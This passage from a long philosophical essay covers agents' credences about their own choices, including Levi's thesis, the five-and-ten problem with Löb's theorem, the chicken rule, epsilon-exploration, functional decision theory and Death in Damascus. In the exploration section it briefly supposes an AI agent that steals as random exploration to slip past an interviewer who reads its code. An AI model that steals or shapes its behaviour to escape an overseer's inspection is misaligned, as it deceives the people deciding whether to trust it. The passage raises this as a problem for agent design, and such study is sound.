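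- Frank Arntzenius builds on Skyrms's model of deliberation. For Arntzenius, deliberation ends when the agent's credences in its options stop moving, and they may stop a long way from 0 or 1.

Arntzenius's theory is the best of these examples because the agent uses the credences to deliberate. It shows that a workable theory of choice can use such credences, which is enough to answer the claim that they could have no role. It doesn't prove that every agent must deliberate this way.

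Levi objects to other theories because they use probabilities for an agent's own acts. Robert Aumann's argument that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium assumes that they start with shared probabilities for everyone's acts, and Levi concludes that this is a serious problem for the argument. Rabinowicz isn't sure that this assumption can be replaced, but he thinks game theory could do without the related assumption that all the players are certain of everyone's rationality, including their own. A player who is certain of being rational, and knows which moves are irrational, is certain that she won't make those moves, which violates even the weak thesis. Rabinowicz suggests that it is usually enough for each player to believe that the others are rational and that they believe the same of everyone else.

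### Evidence about oneself

Some defenders of the strong thesis appeal to the agent's own point of view. Huw Price has argued that, from this point of view, an agent has no evidence about how it will choose. Hájek finds this hard to believe, since the diner can remember past dinners, knows what similar people order, and may feel a slight pull towards red that nobody else could detect. Price has also argued that the agent's special authority over its acts overrides any such evidence. Hájek replies that if so, the onlookers are the ones who should give up their credences, because they lack the agent's special information.

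Jennie Louise discusses the idea that predicting an act involves treating the person as an object moved by outside causes, while deliberating involves assuming the opposite. Hájek answers that we predict our friends' choices all the time while still thinking of them as full agents. He sees no reason why predicting our own choices should be different.

Hájek himself objects that the strong thesis would make credences behave strangely. Under the thesis, a diner who was 50% confident in the morning that they would order red wine would lose that credence when they started deliberating and get a new one when they finished. Bayesians, who think credences should change only in response to evidence, have no rule for a credence that disappears. A diner who is still choosing can also judge that they are more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port. And if someone choosing between two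 universities hears that one has raised its salary offer by $10,000, it seems natural for them to think they are now more likely to go there, even before they decide.

Liu and Price reply that people often temporarily lack a credence. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something important, and she is now working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident, but she hasn't arrived at a new number yet. If deliberating is a way of updating one's view of what one will do, it is just as ordinary to lack a credence about one's choice while deliberating.

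This comparison makes the thesis much less strange, but it supports only a modest version of it. Marple lacks a credence because thinking takes time, and a faster thinker would lack one for less time. A logical inductor never lacks one, since it assigns a probability every day. Liu and Price accept that one could describe Marple as keeping her old credence but flagging it, and they think this is partly a dispute about the word "credence".

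### What I will do and what to do

Liu and Price also offer a deeper reason, taken from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe that it's raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind. You answer the question of whether you believe it by considering whether it's true. Moran calls this transparency. It doesn't hold for other people's beliefs, or for your own past ones. To find out whether you believed yesterday that it would rain today, you have to consult your memory.

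Moran thinks the same is true of action. When someone who is free to choose asks "What am I going to do now?", they answer by considering what there is most reason to do. Moran describes two routes to knowing one's own mind. On the theoretical route, a person collects evidence about themselves as they might about a stranger. On the deliberative route, they make up their mind and so know what it is. In Liu and Price's version of the thesis, someone using the deliberative route is no longer using the theoretical one.

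Moran's view would explain why it is odd to ask a guest who is deciding whether to have toast if they expect to order it. More ordinary explanations are that the guest can't think about two things at once, that their expectation is changing too fast to report, or that they have nothing to add once they have said whether they will have toast. Liu and Price accept that all of these may be true, but a different kind of guest, or one helped by a phone, might not have these problems. If Moran is right, the difficulty is more basic, because a guest who is still deciding hears the question of whether they expect to order toast as the question of whether to have it.

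Transparency counts against any probability, whether 0.3 or 1, that an agent bases on evidence about itself while deliberating, but not against probabilities that come from the deliberation. An agent that has tentatively leaned towards the ten may be fairly confident of taking it, and one that has decided may be certain. James Joyce, a decision theorist who rejects Levi's thesis, treats an agent's beliefs about its decisions as self-fulfilling. Liu and Price think that his dispute with Levi is largely verbal, since both deny that a deliberating agent has to base its view of what it will do on prior evidence.

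The weak point is the claim that an agent can be on only one route at a time. Rabinowicz quotes Howard Sobel, who says that if somebody interrupted our deliberation to ask what we thought we would do, we could switch to that question and find that we already had an opinion. It would be odd if we had formed the opinion only when we heard the question. Hájek similarly notes that people have many credences they aren't attending to. Transparency may describe how an agent answers the question as the one deciding, but it doesn't follow that the agent has lost its other information.

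In the earlier program, one module chooses and another writes forecasts to a log. While the program is choosing between the bills, the log might show a probability of 0.97 that it will pick the ten. Hájek's view allows us to call this the program's credence. Liu and Price would probably say that the log isn't part of the agent in the relevant sense, because the forecasting module doesn't share responsibility for the choice. They say the same about a phone in the agent's pocket. Both descriptions fit the program, and on either one, the choosing module shouldn't treat the forecast as a reason to pick the ten.

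Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek has refuted most of the arguments for the strong thesis but missed the reason people are drawn to it. Her main example, from Berislav Marušić, is a person considering running a marathon who has kept only 30% of their past exercise resolutions. A second person trains reliably but needs to win a place in a lottery, which also gives them a 30% chance of running. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But only the first person can change the 30% by resolving to train, and if they treat it like the odds in a lottery, they mistakenly regard something that is up to them as though it weren't.

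The marathon doesn't quite test Levi's thesis, which concerns only the choice the agent is making now. The 30% figure is about whether the runner will keep choosing to train on many later mornings, and Levi allows people to predict their later choices. Still, the example shows how a prediction can matter to a decision without replacing it. Vavova argues that a smoker deciding whether to quit shouldn't ignore how often people fail. Knowing the odds, they can find support first and avoid trying to quit in a stressful month.

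## How can an agent weigh an option it is certain it will not take?

A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can still compare quitting with smoking, because the smoker thinks either might happen. An agent that is certain it will take a $5 bill has more trouble comparing that with taking a $10 bill. It has to work out what would happen if it took the $10 bill, and the most common way of doing this fails if the agent gives that act probability 0.

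The usual method is to calculate the probability of each outcome given the act:

P(outcome | act) = P(outcome and act) / P(act)

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows that it will keep whichever it takes. If it assigns a 50% probability to taking the ten, the probability of getting $10 given that it takes the ten is 0.5/0.5, or 1. If it assigns a probability of one in a million, the calculation is 0.000001/0.000001, which is still 1. But if it assigns a probability of 0, the calculation is 0/0, which is undefined, so the expected payoff of taking the ten is undefined too. Demski and Garrabrant use this calculation to show how an agent's knowledge of its own behaviour can interfere with its choice.

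The arithmetic therefore still works when the agent is extremely confident, and fails only at credence 1. This problem is separate from Levi's claim that certainty removes options, since it arises even if everyone agrees that the agent could pick up the ten.

### Conditioning on an act and intervening on it

Evidential decision theory needs these conditional probabilities because it ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent, Eve, who follows this theory and has to choose between $1 and $100. If Eve is certain that she will take the $1, she can't condition on taking the $100. Their formula leaves out any act with probability 0, so she takes the $1. They credit Spohn with the general point that such an agent could do anything, given a suitably extreme starting credence.

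Being certain of her decision can even keep Eve from making a bad choice. In another of their examples, she hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor sends her a letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be evidence that the house has no termites, so Eve pays, even though paying has no effect on termites. If she had been certain that she would refuse, she couldn't have evaluated paying and would have kept her money. Yudkowsky and Soares think this counts against the theory, since Eve does well only if somebody else works out the best act and convinces her that she will choose it.

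In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the decision theorist Schwarz denies that evidential decision theory requires Eve to take the $1. To show that it does, one seems to need two assumptions, that an act with probability 0 has an undefined expected payoff and that any defined expected payoff is better than an undefined one. Schwarz sees no reason to accept the second, and points out that many people, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have argued against the first.

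The first assumption fails for some kinds of certainty. An endless run of heads from a fair coin has probability 0, but given such a run, the first toss certainly landed heads. A theory that treats conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek prefers, allows for this because it doesn't define them as ratios. An agent could likewise have credence 0 in taking the ten and credence 1 in getting $10 if it does. But the ratio of its other credences no longer determines that conditional credence, so the agent could instead be sure of getting nothing if it took the ten. As long as it keeps taking the five, its experience will never correct that belief.

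Schwarz is also right about the second assumption. A program has to do something when a division fails. The programmer can have it skip the act, but that choice doesn't follow from the idea of ranking acts by their news value.

Causal decision theory avoids the division. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, it treats the dependence of outcomes on acts as causal rather than merely evidential. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version based on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the agent has a diagram of what causes what. To evaluate taking the ten, the agent sets its act to "ten" in the diagram and recalculates only what the act affects. It uses P(outcome | do(ten)) in place of P(outcome | ten). Setting the act overrides whatever the agent believed about it, so the calculation works even if the agent's credence in taking the ten is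 0.

The two methods can disagree even when no probability is 0. If you learn that a sensible person took $1 and left $100, you might suspect that they had a good reason, such as a man nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. But if someone who took the $100 had taken the $1 instead, with everything else the same, they would be $99 poorer.

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case of disagreement. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. An evidential agent that isn't already certain of its choice takes only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the box is full. A causal agent reasons that it can't change what is in the box. If p is the probability that the box is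 full, the opaque box alone is worth 1,000,000p and both boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Both boxes come out ahead for every p, so the agent can be practically certain beforehand that it will take both without upsetting the comparison. (In other cases, such as the traveller who is trying to avoid Death, a causal agent's self-prediction can change which act looks better. But the comparison still has a definite answer.)

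The causal agent needs a diagram in which its act is separate from everything else. We can easily draw one for the two bills because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, we look at the problem from outside and can imagine putting different agents into the same situation. An agent that is part of the world can't observe what would result from acts it doesn't perform.

### The five-and-ten problem

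Slepnev's algorithm, which searches for proofs of what each act would yield, uses no probabilities and so never divides by zero. Proofs bring a different difficulty, however. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing it first. ("UDT" is updateless decision theory, the approach that grew out of Wei Dai's proposal.)

Demski and Garrabrant's version has an agent program and a universe program, each with access to the other's code. The agent program has three steps:

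1. Spend some time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes the five, it gets x, and if the agent takes the ten, it gets y," where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

The universe program pays $5 if the agent takes the five and $10 if it takes the ten. The agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. If it searches long enough for a proof, it always takes the five.

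The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It concerns any proof system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. In words, if the system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. With □φ for "φ is provable," this is

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □φ → φ, which says that φ is true if the system can prove it, only when it can prove φ itself. If it could prove □φ → φ when φ was "0 = 1," for example, it could prove that 0 = 1.

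Now let φ be "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0." The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that φ is provable.
2. A long enough search will then find a proof of φ, or of another statement in which the five does better, and the agent will take the five.
3. The universe will pay $5, so the first half of φ is true.
4. The agent won't take the ten. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of φ is true as well.
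5. So if φ is provable, it is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out too, and it proves □φ → φ.
6. By Löb's theorem, φ is provable.
7. The agent finds a suitable proof and takes the five.

Everything the agent proved is true. Because the agent doesn't take the ten, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" is true, and so is "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10." Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The agent needed a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if it took the ten, and the "if" of standard logic doesn't provide one.

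If the search is too short to find the proof, the agent takes the ten by default, so an agent with less time to think can do better. Thinking longer doesn't help an agent that has found the proof, because the proof is valid.

In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 post, Demski explains that a matching argument doesn't make the agent take the ten because the agent's code treats the two bills differently. A single proof that the five is better is enough to make the agent take the five, but a proof that the ten is better isn't enough to make it take the ten, because it might also find a proof favouring the five. If a programmer swapped the two bills in the code, the same argument would lead the agent to take the ten.

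A more even-handed agent could look for any proof of what both acts yield and then take the better act. If it tries short proofs first, it will take the ten here, because there is a short proof from the universe's code that the five pays $5 and the ten pays $10. But misleading proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If a programmer replaced the universe with a more complicated program that provably pays the same amounts, the shortest proof might be a misleading one that avoids analyzing the added complexity.

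In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) gives a version of the argument that begins with certainty about the act. Suppose the agent can prove that it will take the five. It can then prove that it won't take the ten, and therefore that if it takes the ten, it gets $0. If it also knows that its search would reach this proof before any other proof about the ten, it can prove that it will compare $5 with $0 and take the five. So a proof that it will take the five would lead it to take the five, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The argument works only if the agent knows a lot about its own search order, and Benson-Tilsen calls this kind of self-knowledge dangerous.

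This agent can be certain of its decision before making it, because it has a proof of what it will do, and it is right. But it still ends up with $5 less than it could have had.

One commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's post saw nothing wrong with the agent's design, since the agent isn't programmed to get as much money as possible. Demski replied that the design is still bad, because the agent takes $5 when $10 is available, and that someone unaware of the problem could easily write such code. People had seriously proposed something like it.

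Demski also compares the agent with a person who knows they will take the $10. If asked what would happen if they took the $5, they might give an absurd answer, such as that they would have to be blind. This does no harm, because they still take the $10. Absurd beliefs about an act someone won't perform matter only when that act would have been better.

### Adding a little doubt

An obvious remedy is to keep the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do. Even an agent that knows its own code perfectly can't be sure its hardware will work. This uncertainty is enough to avoid dividing by zero, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that it often doesn't lead to sensible comparisons. If an agent is 95% sure it is facing the five-and-ten problem, the misleading argument can still succeed within that 95%.

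Yudkowsky and Soares have an example in which doubt makes the bad choice look reasonable. Eve again chooses between $1 and $100, but there is now a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her and reverse her choice. She would then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose Eve believes that she almost always takes the $1. She reasons that if she takes the $100, a cosmic ray must have struck her, so taking it is worth $100 − $1,000, or −$900. She therefore takes the $1. Her belief about herself is accurate, and so is her belief that people like her lose $900 when they take the $100.

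By the same arithmetic, if Eve had first believed that she almost always takes the $100, she would have valued taking the $1 at −$999 and taken the $100. Because she has some doubt about what she will do, she can assign a value to both acts, but the value of the unlikely act depends entirely on what she thinks would explain her doing it.

In the 2018 comments, someone called Gurkenglas proposed a more careful use of doubt. The agent chooses probabilities for the two bills instead of choosing a bill, and it may never choose a probability of exactly 0. It then looks for a proof of how its expected payoff depends on those probabilities. Let ε be the smallest probability it can give to an act. If it proved that the five yields $5 and the ten yields $0, it would take the ten with probability ε, and by its own reckoning it would expect

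5(1 − ε) + 0 · ε = 5 − 5ε

But the universe really pays $10 for the ten, so the true expected payoff is

5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε

If ε is 0.01, these are $4.95 and $5.05. The misleading statement would then be false even if it were provable, so step 5 of the argument fails and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

Garrabrant replied that this is more than a grain of uncertainty, because the agent does take the ten with a small probability. If it were merely uncertain and never took the ten, its uncertainty "would not be justified," because an agent that understood its own code would see that the chance was 0. Gurkenglas wanted ε to be an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than any ordinary one, so that the unlikely act would never happen. This seems to leave the proposal open to Garrabrant's objection, since the agent would treat as possible an act that its own code never carries out.

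Garrabrant also described a case in which the agent has a twin with the same code. Both face the same two bills, and if they take different bills, both get nothing. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the ten. Since the twins always do the same thing, the agent can prove that its payoff is 5 + 5p. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove that its twin takes the five, in which case its own payoff is 5 − 5p. Gurkenglas hadn't specified what to do with two conflicting answers, so Garrabrant assumed that the agent would then take the five, which completes the argument that both twins take it.

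The agent in this example disregards any proof of what it will do, because there is always a chance that it will do otherwise. But it accepts a proof of what its twin will do, which amounts to a proof about itself. Garrabrant argues that the proposal depended on separating the agent from its surroundings, and that it wrongly counts the twin as part of the surroundings.

Gurkenglas answered that the twin's choice would be uncertain as well. If each twin independently takes the five with probability ε, they match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², so the agent can't prove that they will match. Its expected payoff would be 10(1 − ε)² + 5ε², or almost $10. This answers the twin case if both twins really do sometimes act at random, but the first objection still applies if they only pretend to.

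### Really taking the other act

Garrabrant's objection is a reason to have the agent actually take each act occasionally, which he and Demski call epsilon-exploration. In the choice between the two bills, exploring 1% of the time costs an average of 5 cents a choice, and over many similar choices the agent learns that taking the ten pays $10.

An agent that never takes an option can hold a mistaken belief about it forever. This can happen even with a logical inductor, a market in sentences that learns the agent's habits. Suppose an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill by taking whichever the market expects to pay more, and one very rich trader keeps betting that the ten would pay nothing if the agent took it. The agent takes the five, so the market cancels the bet because its condition wasn't met, and the trader gets its money back. The trader can repeat the bet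 every day. The market's prices can satisfy every requirement for a logical inductor while the agent takes the five forever.

The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. An agent following this rule behaves like the one that takes the ten only while its credence in doing so is below some threshold, but here a programmer builds in the behaviour to keep the agent from becoming certain.

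Exploring has two serious problems. Some acts can't be undone, and an agent that keeps exploring may eventually shut itself off. An act can also have different results depending on whether the agent performs it at random or as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. If the agent steals only as a rare random exploration, the interviewer may fail to predict it or may excuse it as a one-off. The agent could learn from this that stealing is profitable, but if it began to steal as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see that in its code and not hire it.

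### The chicken rule

The chicken rule prevents an agent from proving what it will decide, without adding randomness. In Nesov's version, as Benson-Tilsen describes it, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action before it looks for proofs of payoffs. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action.

If the proof system proves only truths, the agent will never find a proof that it won't take an option, because it would respond by taking that option, making the proved statement false. The rule is therefore never triggered. Since the agent can't prove that it won't take the ten, it can't prove "if I take the ten, I get $0" merely by showing that the condition is false. It can still prove from the universe's code that taking the ten yields $10, so it takes the ten.

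Benson-Tilsen shows that something like this rule is unavoidable for one class of simple agents. These agents can find out whether any statement is provable. For each act, they go through a list of possible payoffs and record the first one they can prove. If an agent first checks whether the five yields $5 and whether the ten yields $0, the misleading argument succeeds and the agent takes the five. Now consider an agent that starts with the highest possible payoff, $10, for both acts. If it could prove that it wouldn't take the ten, it could also prove that the ten yields $10. It would then take the ten, so there can be no proof that it won't. Starting with the highest payoff therefore works like the chicken rule. According to Benson-Tilsen's theorem, if a designer knows only which acts and payoffs are possible, no other order guarantees that the agent will choose the best act.

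Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities, because an agent that performs any act to which it gives probability 0 may give that act an infinitesimal probability instead.

Garrabrant adds that the rule was designed for agents that can draw every consequence of what they prove. An agent with a more haphazard method might never prove "I take the five" but still prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2." The rule wouldn't apply to the longer statement, which the agent could use to complete the misleading argument.

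Proof-based agents can also misjudge an act when its payoff depends on a logical fact. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent that chooses act 1 if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that act 1 would yield 10. Otherwise, it chooses act 2, which yields 5. Act 1 yields 10 if those axioms are consistent and 0 if they aren't. Nearly all mathematicians believe they are consistent, so act 1 looks like the better choice.

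Suppose, however, that the agent chooses act 1. It must have proved that act 1 yields 10. The axioms are also strong enough to prove that it chooses act 1, because this only requires checking a search that succeeded. Together, the two proofs imply that the payoff is 10, which means the axioms are consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, axioms of this kind can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent. The axioms would therefore be inconsistent, and the payoff would be 0.

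This is a valid proof that if the agent chooses act 1, it gets 0. So if arithmetic is consistent, the agent never finds the proof it is looking for and takes 5. Yet choosing act 1 wouldn't make arithmetic inconsistent. The chicken rule doesn't help either, because if an agent found a proof that it wouldn't choose act 1 and chose it in response, it would have shown that the axioms were inconsistent in another way.

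In a later proposal, the agent reasons about a modified copy of itself that always takes the ten in this choice, and proves what payoff the copy would receive. Because the copy does take the ten, the "if" statement no longer has a false condition, and the misleading argument can't arise. Benson-Tilsen had already noted that an agent could evaluate its actions correctly by considering other programs in its place, but he set the idea aside because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves.

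In the twin case, this method leaves out the link between the twins' choices. If the agent imagines replacing itself with a copy that always takes the ten, its twin still runs the original code. If that code takes the five, the copy would get nothing. The agent would therefore keep taking the five, although both twins would get $10 if their shared code took the ten. In a later comment on the 2018 post, Demski says that the five-and-ten problem goes away whenever an agent can treat itself as separate from its environment. The difficulty is finding a method that works without that separation.

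### Knowing the procedure and knowing its output

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory to handle cases involving twins and predictors. As in Dai's proposal, the agent treats its decision as the output of a function and considers what would happen if that function returned each possible output everywhere it runs, including in its twin. If the function returned "ten," both twins would take the ten and get $10. In Newcomb's problem, the agent supposes that the predictor's forecast would change with its choice, so it values taking the opaque box alone at $990,000 and taking both boxes at $11,000.

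This method also works when the agent is certain of its output. An agent that understands the theory can be practically certain that it will take only the opaque box, and therefore about 99% sure that the box is full. The agent still leaves the extra $1,000, because to evaluate taking both boxes, it supposes that its function had a different output, in which case the box would probably be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent needs a name for its function's output to reason about it, but doesn't need to know what the output is.

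The theory requires the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. If a function returns "ten" for a certain input, it couldn't have returned anything else, just as 6,288 + 1,048 couldn't have been anything but 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. Their formula relies on someone supplying a diagram of everything that depends on the function's output.

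Schwarz has three worries about this. First, in ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a false supposition. If this also holds for the agent's suppositions, then if it took both boxes, it would find a million dollars in the box, an empty box, and a round square. The five-and-ten agent has a similar problem because it can prove both that the ten yields $0 and that it yields $10. Second, the agent's credences may no longer follow the rules of probability, since it would presumably still be certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic rules out. Third, it is unclear how much else should change. If the agent supposes that its function gives a different answer to one problem, should it also suppose different answers to others?

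Schwarz also asks why the agent should be certain that it follows functional decision theory, and why it should keep that certainty while supposing a different output. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes both boxes. Such agents exist, so it would not be supposing anything impossible.

Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, although he favours causal decision theory himself. "My decision function" can mean the function I actually run, or it can mean whichever function I run, which might have been a different one. On the second reading, my decision function could have had another output, because I could have been running another function. Kocurek thinks this reading is enough to get the results that supporters of functional decision theory want.

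Suppose an agent is choosing between a five-dollar bill on the left and a ten-dollar bill on the right, and it isn't sure whether its rule is "take the larger bill" or "take the bill on the left." It can suppose that its rule returns "five" by supposing that it runs the second rule. But if it is certain that it runs the first rule, and stays certain under every supposition, then it can suppose that its rule returns "five" only by supposing that the larger of 5 and 10 is 5, which is impossible. Kocurek therefore argues that an agent needs impossible suppositions only if it is certain which function it implements.

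Few people have that kind of certainty about themselves. Kocurek mentions possible exceptions, such as someone who learns their decision procedure through years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist who is completely convinced by one theory. Such certainty is a more natural assumption for a program that can read its own source code, the kind of agent functional decision theory was originally meant for.

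Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even for such an agent, because we can understand an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what the agent's words mean. The theorist describing the agent keeps the ordinary meanings of "not" and "and," and the agent's credences can still obey the rules of probability when stated in the theorist's terms. This is a good answer to Schwarz's worry about probability, but Kocurek accepts that it leaves open which changes of meaning the agent should consider. Until that is settled, the agent can't tell whether the opaque box would have been empty.

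An agent that is certain of its procedure can also weigh its options more easily than one that is certain of its output. The agent with the two envelopes knows its function but doesn't know the output until it works out the digit of pi. One of the outputs it is considering is mathematically impossible, but the agent doesn't know which, so it can condition on either without dividing by zero. An agent that believes an observer's report that it will take the five may be certain of its output while knowing very little about its procedure. It can't use the ratio formula to condition on taking the ten, but it doesn't have to suppose anything impossible to consider that option, since for all it knows, its rule could have been different.

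An agent that has deduced from its code that it will take the five has the most trouble, because taking the ten would contradict what it knows about that code. Treating conditional probabilities as basic was enough for the endless run of heads, which could have happened, but it doesn't determine what the agent should expect on a supposition it can prove false.

Certainty about its own decision is most harmful to two kinds of agent. An evidential agent that calculates conditional probabilities as ratios cannot assign a value to an act it has ruled out. An agent that searches for proofs can assign that act any value if it can prove what it will do before comparing its options. Both agents lose out if the act they have ruled out is the better one. Causal and functional decision theory can compare the options however certain the agent is, but only if the agent already has a correct account of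 what depends on its choice.

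## When does a belief about one's own choice make itself true or false?

An agent's confidence about what it will do can help cause what it does. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short online post, gives the example of self-confidence. People who think they are competent believe they can improve, so they work at it and become more competent. People who think they are incompetent don't believe they can improve, and they get worse. Either belief tends to make itself true, so checking it against the outcome won't show that someone should have held the other one.

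A response function, r, describes this kind of influence. If the agent's credence that it will perform an act is c, then r(c) is the probability that it will. A fixed point is a credence for which r(c) = c, so it remains correct once its own effect is counted. Beliefs don't affect most of the things they are about, such as tomorrow's weather, and in those cases the response function is flat and has exactly one fixed point. An agent that takes a $10 bill over a $5 bill whatever it believes about itself also has a flat response function, with r(c) = 1 for every c. An agent that is certain it will perform an act can count on being right only if r(1) = 1.

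### A motor that responds to belief

Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, imagines a robot whose motor responds to the robot's own credence that the motor will run. Someone who reviewed the post suggested a formula that fits such a motor:

r(c) = ½ + ½∛(2c − 1)

This has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. If the robot starts with a credence of 0.6, the motor will run with probability 0.79. If the robot notices this and raises its credence to 0.79, the probability rises to 0.92, and further corrections raise it to 0.97 and 0.99. Starting from 0.4, the credence falls to 0.21, 0.08 and 0.03. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are stable, because a credence near either of them moves closer when the robot corrects it. The fixed point at ½ is unstable, because any departure from it grows. This robot can be certain that the motor will run, or certain that it won't, and be right either way.

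The reviewer's other formula, r(c) = ½ + ½(2c − 1)³, has the same three fixed points, but only the middle one is stable. A credence of 0.9 falls to 0.76, then 0.57, then 0.50. A robot that was certain would still be correct, but one that fell even slightly short of certainty would drift away from it.

A device that does the opposite of what is predicted, like the box that flashes whichever light wasn't forecast, may have no fixed point. Suppose the motor runs if the credence is below ½ and stays off otherwise. Then r(c) is 1 when c is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so it never equals c.

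The sudden jump is essential here. If the response instead falls in a steep straight line, from 1 at a credence of 0.49 to 0 at a credence of 0.51, then a credence of 0.5 produces a probability of 0.5. Any continuous response function has a fixed point, because r(c) can't be below c when c is 0 or above it when c is 1, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to choices among several acts. (Logical inductors settle close to the threshold in such cases for much the same reason.)

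Demski defends the continuity assumption by saying that the function represents the agent's own view of its influence, and that continuity is a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. This is reasonable for an agent that can't read its own credences exactly. But if the device can read them exactly, its behavior still jumps, and the motor never runs if the robot settles on 0.5.

The robot also has to be careful how it looks for the fixed point. With the steep line, a robot that starts at 0.505 and always adopts the probability its last credence produced will go to 0.25, then to 1, and then alternate between 0 and 1 forever. To reach the fixed point, it needs to move only a small part of the way toward the new probability each time.

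### Death in Damascus

A belief about one's own choice can undermine itself even without a defiant device, as in a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, adapting a much older story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death's appointment with him was there all along, and Death finds him. In the version that decision theorists use, Death wrote his appointment book weeks ago from a reliable prediction of where the man would be. The man knows this and has to decide whether to stay or flee.

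Say that survival is worth 10 to him and a peaceful evening at home is worth 1, and that Death's predictions are right 99% of the time. The payoffs are:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 11 |
| Flee | 10 | 0 |

Let s be the man's credence that he will stay. His credence that Death is in Damascus is then 0.99s + 0.01(1 − s), or 0.01 + 0.98s. A causal decision theorist holds Death's location fixed when comparing the two acts, which gives these values:

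- Staying: 10.9 − 9.8s
- Fleeing: 0.1 + 9.8s

If the man is certain that he will stay, staying is worth 1.1 and fleeing 9.9, so he should flee. If he is certain that he will flee, staying is worth 10.9 and fleeing 0.1, so he should stay. The two acts are equally good only when s is about 0.55, where each is worth 5.5. A man who always does what causal decision theory currently favors therefore behaves like the defiant motor, with a threshold of 0.55 instead of 0.5.

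*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) concludes that a causal agent in this position can't rationally be certain of its choice before making it. If it is certain it will flee, then either it stays and was wrong, or it flees and does the act its own theory ranks as worse. Its credences can obey every rule of probability, but it can't be certain, be right, and follow its theory all at once. This conflict depends on the stakes. If an evening at home were worth more than 9.8, staying would look better even to a man who was certain he would stay, so he could be certain without any conflict.

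Evidential decision theory recommends staying. If the man learned that he was going to flee, he would be 99% sure that Death was in Aleppo, so fleeing is worth 0.01 × 10, or 0.1. By the same reasoning, staying is worth 1.1. Neither figure depends on s, although the usual ratio formula can't evaluate an act to which he gives credence 0. Functional decision theory gets the same figures by supposing that Death's prediction varies with the output of the man's decision procedure, and it can evaluate acts with credence 0. A man who follows it has a flat response function and can be certain that he will stay. The instability therefore comes from how causal decision theory compares the acts, since the other two theories give stable recommendations in the same case.

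The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that whatever lets a predictor foresee a rational choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an evidential agent that knew these fully would learn nothing more about the prediction from its act. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, models an agent that gains this knowledge gradually as it deliberates. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent can end up taking both boxes, as a causal agent would. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies the model to the man in Damascus and finds that whether an evidential agent reaches a decision depends on exactly how the link between act and prediction weakens.

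### Deliberation as movement

A causal agent that is 90% sure of staying has a reason to flee. But that is also a reason to think it is less likely to stay than it thought, which makes fleeing look less attractive. The model of deliberation in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (Skyrms 1990) fits this process because the agent keeps shifting credence towards acts that look better than its present state of indecision. *Dynamic Deliberation* (Harper 1993) explains that the value of that state is the average value of the acts, weighted by the agent's credences in them. The agent is at an equilibrium when further deliberation would leave those credences unchanged.

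One rule for how far to shift at each step comes from a construction by the mathematician John Nash. *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online calculator for such problems, uses it in this form:

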